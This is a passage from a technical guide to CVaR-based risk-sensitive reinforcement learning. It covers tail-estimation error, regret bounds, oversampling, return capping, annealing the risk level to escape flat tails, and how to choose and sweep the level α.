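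If B's disaster rate were 0.001, its true CVaR at α = 0.05 would be 10.96. Two thirds of batches would contain no disaster and give an estimate of 12. About 27% would contain exactly one and give 9.4. The returns in a batch without disasters are all the same, so the standard error estimated from that batch would be zero, making its estimate look more reliable than those from batches that contained a disaster.

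Choosing a milder level, meaning a larger α, doesn't help much with estimating the effect of disasters. A disaster lowers CVaR by pD/α, and the error in estimating this effect is about D√p / (α√N). Raising α shrinks both by the same factor, so the ratio of error to effect stays at about 1/√(pN). If the designer expects ten disasters in the sample, the error is about 32% of the effect at any level above the disaster rate.

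### How the cost of learning grows

These errors concern a single fixed policy. A learning agent must also find good actions, and *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) analyses how the agent's regret depends on the level. Regret in each episode is the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the agent's current policy, and total regret is the sum of these gaps over K episodes. The analysis covers problems with finite numbers of states, S, and actions, A, with returns scaled to between 0 and 1.

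For levels below 0.5, they prove that in the hardest problems every algorithm has a regret of at least the order of

√(SAK/α)

The average gap per episode is then on the order of √(SA/(αK)), so the agent needs about five times as many episodes to reach the same average gap at level 0.01 as at 0.05.

The proof compares two slot machines that pay 1 when they succeed and 0 when they fail. The first fails with probability α and the second with probability α − ε, so their CVaRs at level α are 0 and ε/α. At α = 0.01, failure rates of 1% and 0.9% give a CVaR gap of 0.1. At α = 0.05, the same gap requires rates of 5% and 4.5%. Telling 1% from 0.9% takes about five times as many plays as telling 5% from 4.5%, so at a low level, a difference in failure rates that changes the CVaR substantially is hard to detect from data.

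Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the returns of every policy have a continuous distribution whose density stays above some minimum. Without that assumption, they guarantee only regret of order √(SAK)/α. The number of episodes needed may then grow in proportion to 1/α², so lowering the level from 0.05 to 0.01 could require 25 times as many. Researchers don't yet know whether a better algorithm could close the gap.

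Their continuity assumption makes it possible to locate the quantile. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, the 0.5-quantile is 0, but the median of an odd number of tosses equals 1 with probability 1/2, however many tosses there are. Policy B's outcomes have the same kind of gap between ordinary episodes and disasters. A designer worried about such disasters shouldn't count on the more favourable rate.

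Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study a different objective, nested CVaR (they call it iterated CVaR), so it is not possible to compare their bounds directly with those of Wang and colleagues. To find a policy within ε of the best one, their algorithm needs a number of episodes of at most the order of

[H³S²A / (ε²α²)] × min{1/w, 1/α^(H−1)}

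again leaving out logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, and w is the smallest nonzero probability with which any policy reaches any state at a given step.

The factor 1/α^(H−1) comes from taking the tail at every step. If each transition must fall in the worst fraction α, the path that determines the value may have a probability as low as α^(H−1). For ten steps and α = 0.2, that is about one in two million, although 0.2 looks like a mild level. The multiplier in the bound needn't grow that large, because the formula uses the smaller of two factors. If the agent can reach even the rarest state in one episode out of a thousand, the other factor is 1,000. Du and colleagues prove lower bounds for particular problems, and these contain the same two factors, so better algorithms can't remove them in general.

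As α approaches 0, the objective becomes the lowest possible return. Du and colleagues treat this case separately because their other bounds become infinite. The agent only has to find out which transitions are possible, without estimating their probabilities, and its total regret stays bounded however many episodes it runs. However, the bound grows as the rarest transition becomes rarer, because an agent that has never seen a transition can't tell whether it is very unlikely or impossible.

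Both papers prove worst-case results for problems with finitely many states, while most methods in use train neural networks. The bounds help a designer judge how quickly the amount of data needed grows as the level falls, but not calculate how much data to train on.

### Sampling hard conditions more often

A designer who controls the simulator can make bad episodes more common during training. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the tail, with the quantile known exactly, would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its usual value. That is a reduction of at least 20-fold at α = 0.05 and 100-fold at α = 0.01.

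In practice they approximate the tail with the cross-entropy method, a general technique for sampling rare events. In their driving game, the agent follows a car that chooses a new action every 1.5 seconds and brakes hard with probability 0.002, so only about 4% of the 30-second episodes contain a hard brake. The sampler can change the probabilities of the lead car's actions.

1. Run 80 episodes under the ordinary conditions and 320 under altered ones.
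2. Select the episodes with the lowest returns. The selection always includes enough episodes, about a fifth of the batch, to keep a few outliers from dominating.
3. Refit the altered distribution so that the conditions in the selected episodes become more likely.
4. Weight each altered episode by the probability of its conditions under the ordinary distribution, divided by their probability under the altered one. If the sampler made some conditions ten times as likely, their episodes get a weight of 0.1.

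Researchers can use the sampler without knowing in advance which conditions are dangerous. In a test without an agent, where the score was a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the sampler took only two rounds to lower the sample average from 0.5 to about 0.05, which is the CVaR at α = 0.1.

In the driving game, with a target of 0.01, the full method reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The method also lowered the training level gradually, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. In the guarded maze, with a target of 0.05, the sampler without the gradual schedule failed like the standard method. Successful episodes never entered the tail, so the optimiser never learned from them, and extra episodes with a costly guard couldn't change that.

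The number of ordinary episodes also limits how small α can be. The method uses these episodes to estimate the quantile, and 1% of 80 episodes is less than one, so at α = 0.01 the threshold depends on the single worst episode.

Greenberg and colleagues also restrict the weights to between 0.2 and 5 to keep training stable. This may be harmless in training, but it could badly distort an evaluation. Suppose that a disaster has a true probability of 0.001 and that the simulator raises it to 0.2. The correct weight is 0.005, and 400 episodes then estimate the disaster rate with an error of 10%, compared with about 160% for ordinary sampling. Raising the weight to the minimum of 0.2 would give an estimated rate of about 0.04, forty times too high. A designer who uses altered conditions to estimate CVaR should therefore leave the weights unrestricted and check that a few episodes do not dominate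 the result.

Oversampling works only for conditions that the designer can control and has thought to include. It is probably the best option for a known hazard such as hard braking.

### Learning from episodes outside the tail

Mead and colleagues keep every episode but cap its return, so that training maximizes the average of min(R, C) for some cap C. This doesn't require control of the simulator. With a cap of 8, the ten returns from the first section become −18, 2, 6, 7 and six 8s. The good episodes now all have the same return, but the policy can still learn from them which actions lead to 8 instead of −18.

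They prove that if C is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR at level α, any policy that maximizes the capped average also maximizes CVaR. The worst fraction α of episodes can add at most α times the best achievable CVaR to the average, and the remaining episodes can add at most (1 − α)C. The policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits, so any policy that matches its capped average must also reach both, and therefore has the best CVaR.

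The designer doesn't know this cap in advance, so the algorithm moves C towards the current policy's VaR after each update, but never below a minimum. A reasonable minimum is at or slightly above the CVaR of a simple cautious policy, such as one that bets nothing in a gambling game.

Capping helped most clearly in a harder version of the guarded maze, where the agent loses a point for every step instead of only the first 32. At α = 0.05, all six training runs with capping found the best route for CVaR. A version of PPO that discarded the episodes outside the tail found it in two of six runs, and the standard CVaR policy gradient never reached the goal. In a simpler maze at α = 0.2, capping needed about half as many steps as the PPO version. On a road navigation task at α = 0.05, the two performed similarly, except that two of the eight PPO runs never learned to reach the destination.

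The minimum cap mattered a great deal in the mazes. Setting it to the value in the proof led training to the short, risky route, while lower values worked better. Mead and colleagues think that a low cap at first keeps path length from influencing the policy, so it can explore the longer route. A designer may therefore have to tune the cap as well as α. The experiments stop at α = 0.05, so it is unclear how well capping works at 0.01.

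Capping can't reveal a disaster that the batch doesn't contain. Suppose B's disaster rate is 0.001 and the target level is 0.02, so the safe policy A, which always returns 10, has the higher CVaR. The correct cap is then 10. In a batch without disasters, every episode of both policies scores 10 after capping, so the update gives A no advantage. This is still better than training on the ordinary mean, which would favour B.

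Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, reduce how much the policy has to learn from the tail. They start from the observation that many tasks call for caution only in some situations. On an empty road, for instance, a cautious driver and an ordinary one do much the same thing. Their policy is

π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a | s)

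Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is the probability of using the adjustable policy in state s. The risk-neutral policy can learn from all stored episodes, so only π′ and w depend on the tail episodes for training. In the maze experiment, the cautious route differed from the risk-neutral one mainly at the start, and training raised w there and lowered it later in the route.

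Luo and colleagues used small batches of 50 episodes at α = 0.1 in the maze, 30 at α = 0.1 in a simulated moon landing, and 15 at α = 0.2 for two simulated walking robots, which leaves three to five tail episodes per batch. The mixture learned to avoid the risky region in all of these tasks. The standard method failed in the maze and left the robots near their starting position, although it learned to balance a pendulum with six tail episodes per batch. In the maze, the mixture had a considerable advantage because it was given a risk-neutral policy computed beforehand.

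The method may fail when caution and average performance conflict. In the moon landing task of Luo and colleagues, landing on the right adds a random reward with a mean of zero, so a policy that lands on the left can be best both on average and in the tail. Mead and colleagues added 70 points for landing on the right. At α = 0.2, the mixture settled on the risk-neutral policy, while training with capping produced a policy that landed on the left. This is a serious limitation, since a designer usually lowers α because the two goals conflict.

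Luo and Delage's quantile gradients use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles up to α. An update that raises those quantiles also raises CVaR, so it can supplement the ordinary gradient. Quantiles are also somewhat easier to estimate. In the exponential example with 400 episodes, the standard error is about 5.0 for the 0.01-quantile and 7.1 for CVaR. But estimating the lowest quantiles still requires episodes with returns that low.

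### Extrapolating the tail

The designer could also assume a shape for the tail and use it to estimate outcomes that are too rare to observe. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, uses a family of such shapes, of which the exponential is the simplest. If the designer knows that the worst fifth of returns is exponential, all 80 episodes in that fifth help to estimate its scale. For the policy in the table, this would reduce the standard error at α = 0.01 from 7.1 to about 4.6.

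The improvement comes entirely from the assumption that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the data. That assumption is plausible if severe outcomes are larger versions of mild ones, such as longer delays. It isn't plausible for B, because observing a return of 12 gives no evidence that −40 is possible. The calculation also assumes independent episodes from one fixed policy, so it suits evaluation better than training, where each update can change the tail.

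### Rejecting a level

A designer can check a proposed level against the budget before committing to it.

1. **Set aside evaluation episodes.** Let N be the number of episodes per update and M the number reserved for scoring the finished policy. The M episodes shouldn't include any that helped to choose between versions of the policy. If 25 equally good versions each had an independent standard error of 3.1, the best score among them would be about 6 points too high on average.

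2. **Check the training batches.** Calculate αN. The experiments above don't give a firm minimum, since the standard method failed with 20 tail episodes in one maze and succeeded with 6 on the pendulum. A pilot run is more informative. Compute the gradient from several separate batches without changing the policy. If many of the gradients are zero, or if they point in unrelated directions, the batch is too small for that training level.

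3. **Check the evaluation error.** Decide how large a standard error is acceptable, given the smallest difference in CVaR that would change the decision. Estimate the tail variance and the gap between VaR and CVaR from a pilot sample, and put them into the variance formula with M episodes. Reject the level if the error is too large.

4. **Count the expected disasters.** Multiply M by the probability of the rarest disaster that the level is supposed to cover. If the result is below 3, the evaluation has more than a 5% chance of missing the disaster completely. Even with 3, the estimate of its effect will be very rough.

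A level that fails only the training check may still be usable as a target. The designer can enlarge the batches, oversample hard conditions, cap returns or train at a higher level than the target. If the level fails the evaluation check, better training won't help, and the designer needs more test episodes, properly weighted oversampling, a defensible assumption about the tail's shape, or a higher target level.

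Suppose the budget allows 400 episodes per update and 10,000 for evaluation, the tail is the exponential one in the table, and the designer can accept a standard error of 1 point. At α = 0.01 the standard error is 1.4 points, which is too high. The lowest acceptable level is about 0.02, which leaves 8 tail episodes in each training batch.

The designer may also be worried about a disaster with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode. The evaluation will contain only one such disaster on average, and there is a 37% chance that it will contain none. Raising the CVaR level to 0.05 would reduce the standard error but leave that 37% unchanged. The evaluation would need about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of including the disaster at least once.

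## Lowering the level gradually during training

Learning at a small fixed level can stop, even with large batches. In the CVaR policy gradient, the weight of each tail episode is its return minus the estimated quantile. If all the tail episodes have the same return, that return is the quantile, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change.

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal and every failed episode has a return of −32. In a batch of ten episodes, eight fail and two succeed with a return of 2.

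| Training level | Episode that sets the quantile | Quantile | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2nd worst | −32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5th worst | −32 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 8th worst | −32 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9th worst | 2 | −34 |
| 1 | 10th worst | 2 | −34 |

At levels up to 0.8, the gradient is zero even though a fifth of the batch succeeded. At 0.9, the quantile is the return of a success. That success has a weight of zero, but each failure has a weight of −34, so the update makes the actions that led to failure less likely.

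### Flat tails and blindness to success

A policy has a flat tail of width β if the worst fraction β of its returns are all equal. Greenberg and colleagues call this a tail barrier and point out that policies are prone to it when rewards are discrete. Researchers who analyzed the CVaR policy gradient earlier often overlooked the problem because they assumed continuous returns.

When the flat tail is wider than the training level, both the true gradient and its estimate are zero. A small improvement in the policy does not change the objective. For example, policy B's CVaR at α = 0.01 would stay at −40 if its disaster rate fell from 2% to 1.5%.

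Blindness to success is the training failure that results. Good episodes never enter the worst α fraction, so the optimiser never learns from them, however common they are. To escape, the policy needs a lucky batch in which fewer than αN episodes come from the flat tail. Greenberg and colleagues prove that over n updates with N episodes each,

P(escape) ≤ n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

In their example, α = 0.05, β = 0.25, N = 400 and n = 1,000,000. A batch contains 100 flat-tail episodes on average, and the policy escapes only if some batch contains fewer than 20. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its expected value, puts the chance for one batch at no more than exp(−32), or about 10⁻¹⁴. If a batch contains 20 or more, the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change, so the next batch has the same odds. Summing the bound over a million batches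 gives a probability of escape below 10⁻⁷.

Larger batches make escape less likely, because the share of flat-tail episodes varies less from batch to batch. More data therefore helps with the noisy estimates of the previous section but not with this problem.

The bound is too loose to be useful when the flat tail is only slightly wider than the level. For a width of 0.1, it exceeds 1 after eight updates, but the exact binomial probability of escape is only about 1 in 10,000 per update, so a run of 250 updates would still probably fail. At a width of 0.06, the exact probability is about one in six per update, and the policy would soon escape. A flat tail is therefore a serious obstacle only when it is clearly wider than the training level.

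### A falling training level

The remedy that Greenberg and colleagues propose is annealing, which they call soft risk. Training starts with a level near 1 and lowers it to the target. At update m of M, the training level is

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α)m / (ρM))

Here α is the target level, and the level reaches α after a fraction ρ of training. With M = 250, ρ = 0.8 and α = 0.05, the level reaches 0.05 at update 200.

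| Update | Training level | Tail episodes out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 |
| 50 | 0.7625 | 305 |
| 100 | 0.525 | 210 |
| 150 | 0.2875 | 115 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 250 | 0.05 | 20 |

At a level of 1, the quantile is the best return in the batch, so the gradient can vanish only if every episode has the same return. The optimiser can therefore learn to avoid the flat outcome while the level is still high.

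The schedule doesn't guarantee this, because it works only if the flat tail narrows faster than the level falls. If 60% of episodes still ended in the same failure at update 100, the level of 0.525 would be too low and training would stop. Greenberg and colleagues describe the formula as a heuristic and leave for future work a schedule that adapts to the policy.

### The guarded maze in full

The guarded maze from the first section shows what annealing can do and where it fails. The maze is eight by eight units, and the agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter. It moves one unit left, right, up or down, with some random error, and a step that would end in a wall has no effect. The episode ends when the agent reaches the target or after 160 steps. The rewards and the guard's demands are the same as in that section, and the agent loses at most 32 points for its steps.

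An agent that avoids the guarded zone and never reaches the target therefore always gets a return of −32, which can produce a flat tail.

Greenberg and colleagues trained the standard method at a fixed level of 0.05 for 250 updates. At first, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short route and 10% by the long one. The agent learned to avoid the short route, and the share of long-route episodes rose to as much as 50% by about the fifteenth batch. But none of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so the optimiser never used them.

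After about ten updates, the worst 5% of most batches consisted entirely of episodes that returned −32, so the gradient was zero. The policy kept changing for a while because the optimiser, Adam, carries over part of its previous updates. This didn't help, because those updates had favoured staying away from the guard without reaching the target. In the thirtieth batch, as many as 90% of episodes returned −32.

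| Training method | Mean return | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient, fixed level | −32 | −32 |
| Annealing with harder sampled conditions | 2 | −7 |

Staying put has a better CVaR at 0.05 than the short route, −32 against −63, so the fixed-level agent had improved its tail outcomes before it got stuck. But the long route is much better on both measures.

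The same problem appeared in distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of only their average. An agent that used CVaR both in training and when choosing actions ended with a mean and a CVaR of −32, the same as the fixed-level agent. An agent that used CVaR only to choose actions after ordinary training had a mean of −32 and a CVaR of −39.

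The agent learned the long route only when annealing was combined with harder conditions. Ablations tested each component without the other. With annealing but ordinary sampling, long-route episodes reached the optimiser, but the agent still learned the short, risky route. With harder conditions but a fixed level, it stayed blind to success.

### Why annealing weakens risk aversion

While the training level is high, the optimiser is working on a different objective from the one that the designer chose. At level 1, the guard costs the agent 6.4 points on average. The mean returns of 4 and 2 in the table suggest that the long route costs about 8 more steps, so the short route is better on average. (The detour of sixteen steps in the first section was an assumption.)

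For levels of 0.2 and above, the average loss to the guard within the tail is 6.4/α′. At a level of about 0.8, this equals the loss from an eight-step detour. The schedule falls below that level after about 40 updates, and the objective then favours the long route, but by then the agent may hardly ever try it. As the level falls further, the agent can relearn that the short route is dangerous, but it can't learn the benefits of the long route if that route no longer appears in its batches.

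Starting from a fully trained risk-neutral policy has the same drawback. Greenberg and colleagues report that this, too, only encouraged the short route.

They attribute the combined method's success to annealing, which lets the optimiser learn from good strategies, and to the sampler, which makes the guard frequent enough and its penalty large enough to keep the short route unattractive. The sampler's part in this explanation is puzzling because its weights, described in the previous section, correct for the altered conditions. If the weights were exact, the average update would be the same as under ordinary sampling, so early training would still favour the short route.

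Restricting the weights to between 0.2 and 5 may be part of the answer. Raising the smallest weights to 0.2 gives extra influence to the conditions that the sampler has made much more common, here costly guards. This would make the early updates more cautious than the nominal level implies. Less noisy updates may also help, and the ablations don't separate the two effects. Removing the restriction to get an unbiased gradient might therefore reduce the protection.

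If the designer can't change the simulator's conditions, annealing alone suits tasks where the cautious policy differs only slightly from the risk-neutral one. When the two policies take different routes, as in the maze, return capping is a better candidate, because agents trained with it learned the long route in a harder version of the maze without any change to the guard.

### An ablation on optimal stopping

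Optimal stopping, where the only decision is when to stop and collect a reward, provides a cleaner test of the schedule. In *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, Jeong and Hong (2026) train a policy to exercise a financial option on one of ten dates over three years. If the most expensive of several assets is priced above 100, the option pays the difference, discounted to the present. Otherwise it pays nothing.

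The target level is 0.2, and training takes 6,000 updates with 20 price paths each. The level stays at 1 for the first 25% of training, falls linearly to 0.2 over the next 50%, and then stays there. For the ablation, Jeong and Hong trained at 0.2 from the first update. They numbered the dates from 0 to 9 and counted a run as collapsed if its mean stopping time was below 0.5, which means the policy exercised on the first date more than half the time.

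| Assets | Starting price | CVaR with schedule | CVaR without schedule | Collapsed without schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 18.17 | 17.65 | 0 of 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 29.96 | 29.57 | 0 of 10 |
| 20 | 110 | 41.97 | 10.00 | 10 of 10 |
| 50 | 90 | 33.22 | 33.01 | 0 of 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 46.80 | 46.51 | 0 of 10 |
| 50 | 110 | 60.39 | 60.02 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 90 | 45.00 | 35.88 | 2 of 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 59.84 | 47.68 | 2 of 10 |
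| 100 | 110 | 74.67 | 61.51 | 2 of 10 |
| 200 | 90 | 57.14 | 45.66 | 2 of 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 73.26 | 58.55 | 2 of 10 |
| 200 | 110 | 89.38 | 73.47 | 2 of 10 |

With the schedule, no run collapsed in any of the twelve configurations.

Nearly all the benefit of annealing here comes from preventing collapse, though the averages alone don't show this. With 100 assets and a starting price of 110, the runs without the schedule averaged 61.51. A policy that exercises immediately earns exactly 10. If the two collapsed runs earned that, the other eight averaged about 74.4, almost the same as with the schedule.

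The value of 10 also explains how training gets stuck. Suppose the policy exercises on the first date in more than a fifth of its episodes and the other episodes pay at least 10. The estimated quantile is then 10. For each price path, Jeong and Hong's method compares the payoffs on all ten dates, not only the date the policy chose. But it scores each payoff by its shortfall below the quantile. A payoff of 10 now and a payoff of 40 later both have a shortfall of zero, so the update gives the policy no reason to wait.

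This may also explain why all ten runs failed with 20 assets. With that many assets, waiting until the last date pays less than 10 on about one price path in 400. Almost all of the gradient comes from these paths, and it favours exercising earlier. With 50 assets, such paths occur about once in three million, so there is almost no gradient towards exercising earlier. This doesn't explain why two runs collapsed with 100 or 200 assets but none did with 50.

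The repeated rate of two collapses in ten runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because every configuration used the same ten random seeds. The same two starting networks may have failed each time. A second set of twelve configurations, with assets of unequal volatility, produced exactly the same pattern of collapses.

The comparison is also slightly flawed because a rounding error made the scheduled runs use the third-lowest of 20 rewards as the final quantile, while the unscheduled runs used the fourth-lowest. This is unlikely to explain the collapses, since the third-lowest reward corresponds to a stricter level and the runs that used it survived.

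Like annealing, return capping and the quantile gradients of Luo and Delage had no collapsed runs in the same twelve configurations, while the standard CVaR policy gradient collapsed in up to three of ten runs. The quantile gradients achieved a CVaR close to that of annealing but took four to five times as long to train. Return capping needed a minimum cap, which Jeong and Hong calculated from policies already trained with their own method.

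Even a successful schedule ends at the target level, where estimates are noisy because the tail is small. With 20 price paths in a batch, a target of 0.05 leaves one path in the tail, so the lowest reward sets the quantile. Jeong and Hong therefore tried a moving average of the quantile over successive updates. This raised CVaR by 3 to 7 points at a target of 0.05, but by less than 1 point at 0.1.

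### Other schedules

Starting with the ordinary mean predates the analysis of flat tails. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains simulated walking robots whose mass, friction and other physical properties vary between episodes. Using only the worst episodes from the beginning made learning unstable when the level was small, so *EPOpt* trains at a level of 1 for a few updates and then switches directly to the target.

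Their explanation is that an update on the tail mostly penalises poor episodes, which may restrict the exploration the policy needs to find good ones. This doesn't depend on tied returns, so a high initial level may be useful even when returns are continuous and the gradient never vanishes.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses a gradual schedule for language models that complete film reviews and online comments. Each completion is an episode, and a separate model scores how positive or non-toxic it is. The optimiser uses whole batches for a fixed number of updates, then reduces the number of completions used in each update at a constant rate until it reaches the target level.

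The language model also starts out trained on positive or non-toxic examples, so it can already produce good completions. In the guarded maze, such a warm start led to the risky route. It is less dangerous here because a polite completion usually scores well both on average and in the tail. Chaudhary and colleagues report better scores than with ordinary fine-tuning, especially on the most toxic prompts, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

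Their tail contains the worst responses in a batch of different prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead states the objective as the CVaR of the responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. The same α can therefore focus training on the hardest prompts or on the worst responses to every prompt.

A schedule can also start out risk-seeking. Oh, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, train teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. At first, each agent chooses the action with the best average over the top quarter of its predicted returns. The range then widens to include all returns, which gives the ordinary mean. In the risk-averse version, it then narrows to the worst quarter (α = 0.25).

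The risk-averse version won more often with the schedule than without it in seven of eight scenarios, and neither version won at all in the eighth. In one very hard scenario, the schedule raised the win rate from 0.2% to 60.7%. Agents that remained risk-seeking throughout didn't succeed in any scenario.

Oh and colleagues compared schedules of 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 steps in one scenario and found that the longer ones did worse. They suggest that a long schedule prolongs exploration at the expense of stable learning. But training lasted eight million steps, so even the longest schedule covered less than 1% of it, and the result is little evidence about whether a schedule covering 80% of training, as in the maze, is too long. They also use the level to guide the choice of individual actions and measure success by win rate, so the experiment is better evidence about exploration than about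 improving outcomes in the worst episodes.

### Choosing the start, the length and the final phase

A batch from the untrained policy gives a lower limit for the starting level. If a fraction β of the episodes share the lowest return, the level has to be higher than β, with a margin for chance. Hoeffding's inequality also works in this direction. When the training level α′ is above β, the probability that a batch has a zero gradient because of the flat tail is at most

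exp(−2N(α′ − β)²)

With 400 episodes, a margin of 0.1 keeps this probability below about 1 in 3,000. With 20 episodes, keeping it below 1 in 100 requires a margin of about 0.34.

Starting at 1 gives the widest margin and is the sensible default, but a lower start might work better where the best average policy is risky. In the maze, about 20% of the untrained agent's episodes failed to reach the target by either route, and the long route becomes better once the level falls to about 0.8. A start at 0.5 would be well above 0.2 and below 0.8. The experiments above didn't include such a start, so a designer would have to compare it with a start at 1.

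Published schedules give little guidance on how long to take lowering the level, because they range from less than 1% of training to 80%. If the level falls too fast, it drops below the width of the flat tail before the policy has learned to avoid the flat outcome. If it falls too slowly, the policy may settle on a risky strategy and stop trying safer ones. A designer could avoid fixing the length in advance by measuring the flat tail in recent batches and lowering the level only when it exceeds the tail's width by a large enough margin.

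Under this rule, the level might never reach the target. If 2% of episodes end in the same unavoidable disaster, a target of 0.01 gives no gradient, however slowly the level approaches it. The designer can then raise the target or score the disasters by severity so that their returns differ. New scores change what CVaR measures, so they should reflect real differences in harm.

The final phase should be long enough for the policy to adapt to the target level. Greenberg and colleagues use the last 20% of training for this phase, and Jeong and Hong use the last 25%. The convergence results in both papers apply only to a constant level. These results also assume conditions that rule out a flat tail wider than that level, so they don't show that a policy will escape from one.

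The final policy isn't necessarily the best. Greenberg and colleagues ran validation episodes every ten updates and kept the policy with the highest CVaR at the target level. In the maze, annealing without harder conditions produced its best validation score early in training, so saving only the final policy would have lost the best-scoring one.

### What to log

The most direct way to detect a vanishing gradient is to count the episodes with returns strictly below the estimated quantile, since only these have nonzero weight. In the maze, the fixed-level agent had no such episodes in most batches after the tenth update, although 5% of each batch was nominally in use. The fraction of episodes that share the lowest return gives an earlier warning, because the designer can watch it approach the training level.

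The size of the gradient is also useful if the designer records it before the optimiser adds anything from previous updates. The change in the policy's parameters can be misleading, since Adam kept changing the maze agent's parameters after its gradient had vanished.

A zero gradient doesn't prove that training has failed. Policy A, which always returns 10, has a flat distribution and may still be the best choice. The designer therefore needs to compare the trained policy with a risk-neutral one on both mean and CVaR. With 20 assets and a starting price of 110, Jeong and Hong's risk-neutral policy had a CVaR of 30.56, so the collapsed value of 10 was clearly a failure. In the maze, the stuck agent had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral agent (−32 versus −63), and the problem was visible only in its lower mean (−32 versus 4).

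None of these measures reliably detects the failure of annealing alone in the maze, because the gradient need not vanish there. To detect it, the designer has to record how often each strategy occurs, both in the whole batch and in the tail episodes that the optimiser uses. If the safe strategy is common in the batch but absent from the tail, the training level is too low. If it is disappearing from the batch while the level is still high, the schedule is training the policy to take the risk.

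These records should cover every random seed separately. If two of ten runs collapse, the average over all ten can make a method that fails one time in five look only slightly worse.

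## Comparing policies trained at several levels

A designer who can train reliably at one level still has to decide which level to use. Published levels are an obvious starting point, but researchers say little about how they chose them. For example, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Distributional Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train policies from recorded data alone. Their method works with several risk measures, and they use CVaR at 0.1 because most recent papers do.

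| Experiment | Level | Reason given for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded maze, Greenberg and colleagues | 0.05 | none |
| Driving game, Greenberg and colleagues | 0.01 | none, though they call 1% extreme |
| Server allocation, Greenberg and colleagues | 0.01 | none for 0.01; they use CVaR because delays matter most when demand peaks |
| Learning from recorded data, Chen and colleagues | 0.1 | most common in recent papers |
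| Language models, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | covers the range with few values and leaves the values in between for testing |

Most of the other experiments described so far used levels between 0.05 and 0.25. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* remarks that no field using CVaR seems to have a generally accepted way to choose α. People usually follow a regulation or try several values, and energy researchers often try levels from 0.1 down to 0.01.

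Using the most common level, 0.1, makes results easier to compare, but its popularity is not evidence that it suits a particular task. The number may also mean something different in the original paper. Chen and colleagues apply α to the predicted return from each recorded state, not to whole episodes. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a set of possible environments, so α is the fraction of environments in which the policy does worst. In one task, a robot has to insert a peg into one of two boxes, and the nearer box only fits small pegs. The environments differ in the size of the peg, which the robot doesn't know.

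Xie and colleagues use the average return within each environment, so a disaster that happened in 1% of episodes in every environment would have its ordinary weight of 1% at every α. A designer who copied a level of 0.1 from such a method to protect against bad episodes would be using a level that did not provide that protection in the original method.

### Setting up a sweep

The alternative is a sweep, which means training policies at several levels and scoring them all in the same way.

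1. Choose a grid of training levels, with finer spacing at small levels.
2. Train several random seeds at each level, with the same method, number of episodes and amount of tuning.
3. Score every policy at every evaluation level, including 1.
4. Plot the mean of each policy against its CVaR at one fixed evaluation level.
5. Discard any policy that is clearly worse than another on both measures.
6. Choose one of the remaining policies and test it again on fresh episodes.

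The grid should include a level of 1, which gives the risk-neutral policy for comparison. Its lowest level should be one the available data can support.

Small levels need finer spacing because CVaR changes faster there. For a fixed policy with continuous returns, the slope of CVaR with respect to α is

(VaR_α − CVaR_α) / α

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* uses this slope to bound how much CVaR can change between two levels. The bound is the difference between the levels times the range of possible returns, divided by the smallest level considered.

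In the earlier example of an exponential tail with a scale of 10, moving the level from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the policy's CVaR by 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 points. Moving from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers it by the same amount, although that step is only a tenth as long. A grid of levels that roughly halve each time, such as 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, is therefore a better default than a grid with equal gaps.

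Even a sensible grid can miss the level at which the best policy changes. In the guarded maze, the long route becomes better than the short one at a level of about 0.8, so a designer who tried only 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 would find the same best route each time and might conclude that α has no effect. If the designer already knows two competing strategies, the formula pD/m from the section on catastrophes roughly estimates the level at which they tie, and the grid should have levels on both sides of it. Otherwise, it makes sense to start with a coarse sweep and then add levels between neighbours whose policies behave differently.

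The number of seeds needed depends on how often training fails. If one run in five collapses, as in some of the option-exercise experiments, there is a 33% chance that none of five seeds will collapse. Ten seeds reduce this to 11%, and getting it below 5% takes fourteen, or 84 training runs across six levels. Running a few seeds at every level and adding more only at the levels that look promising takes less compute.

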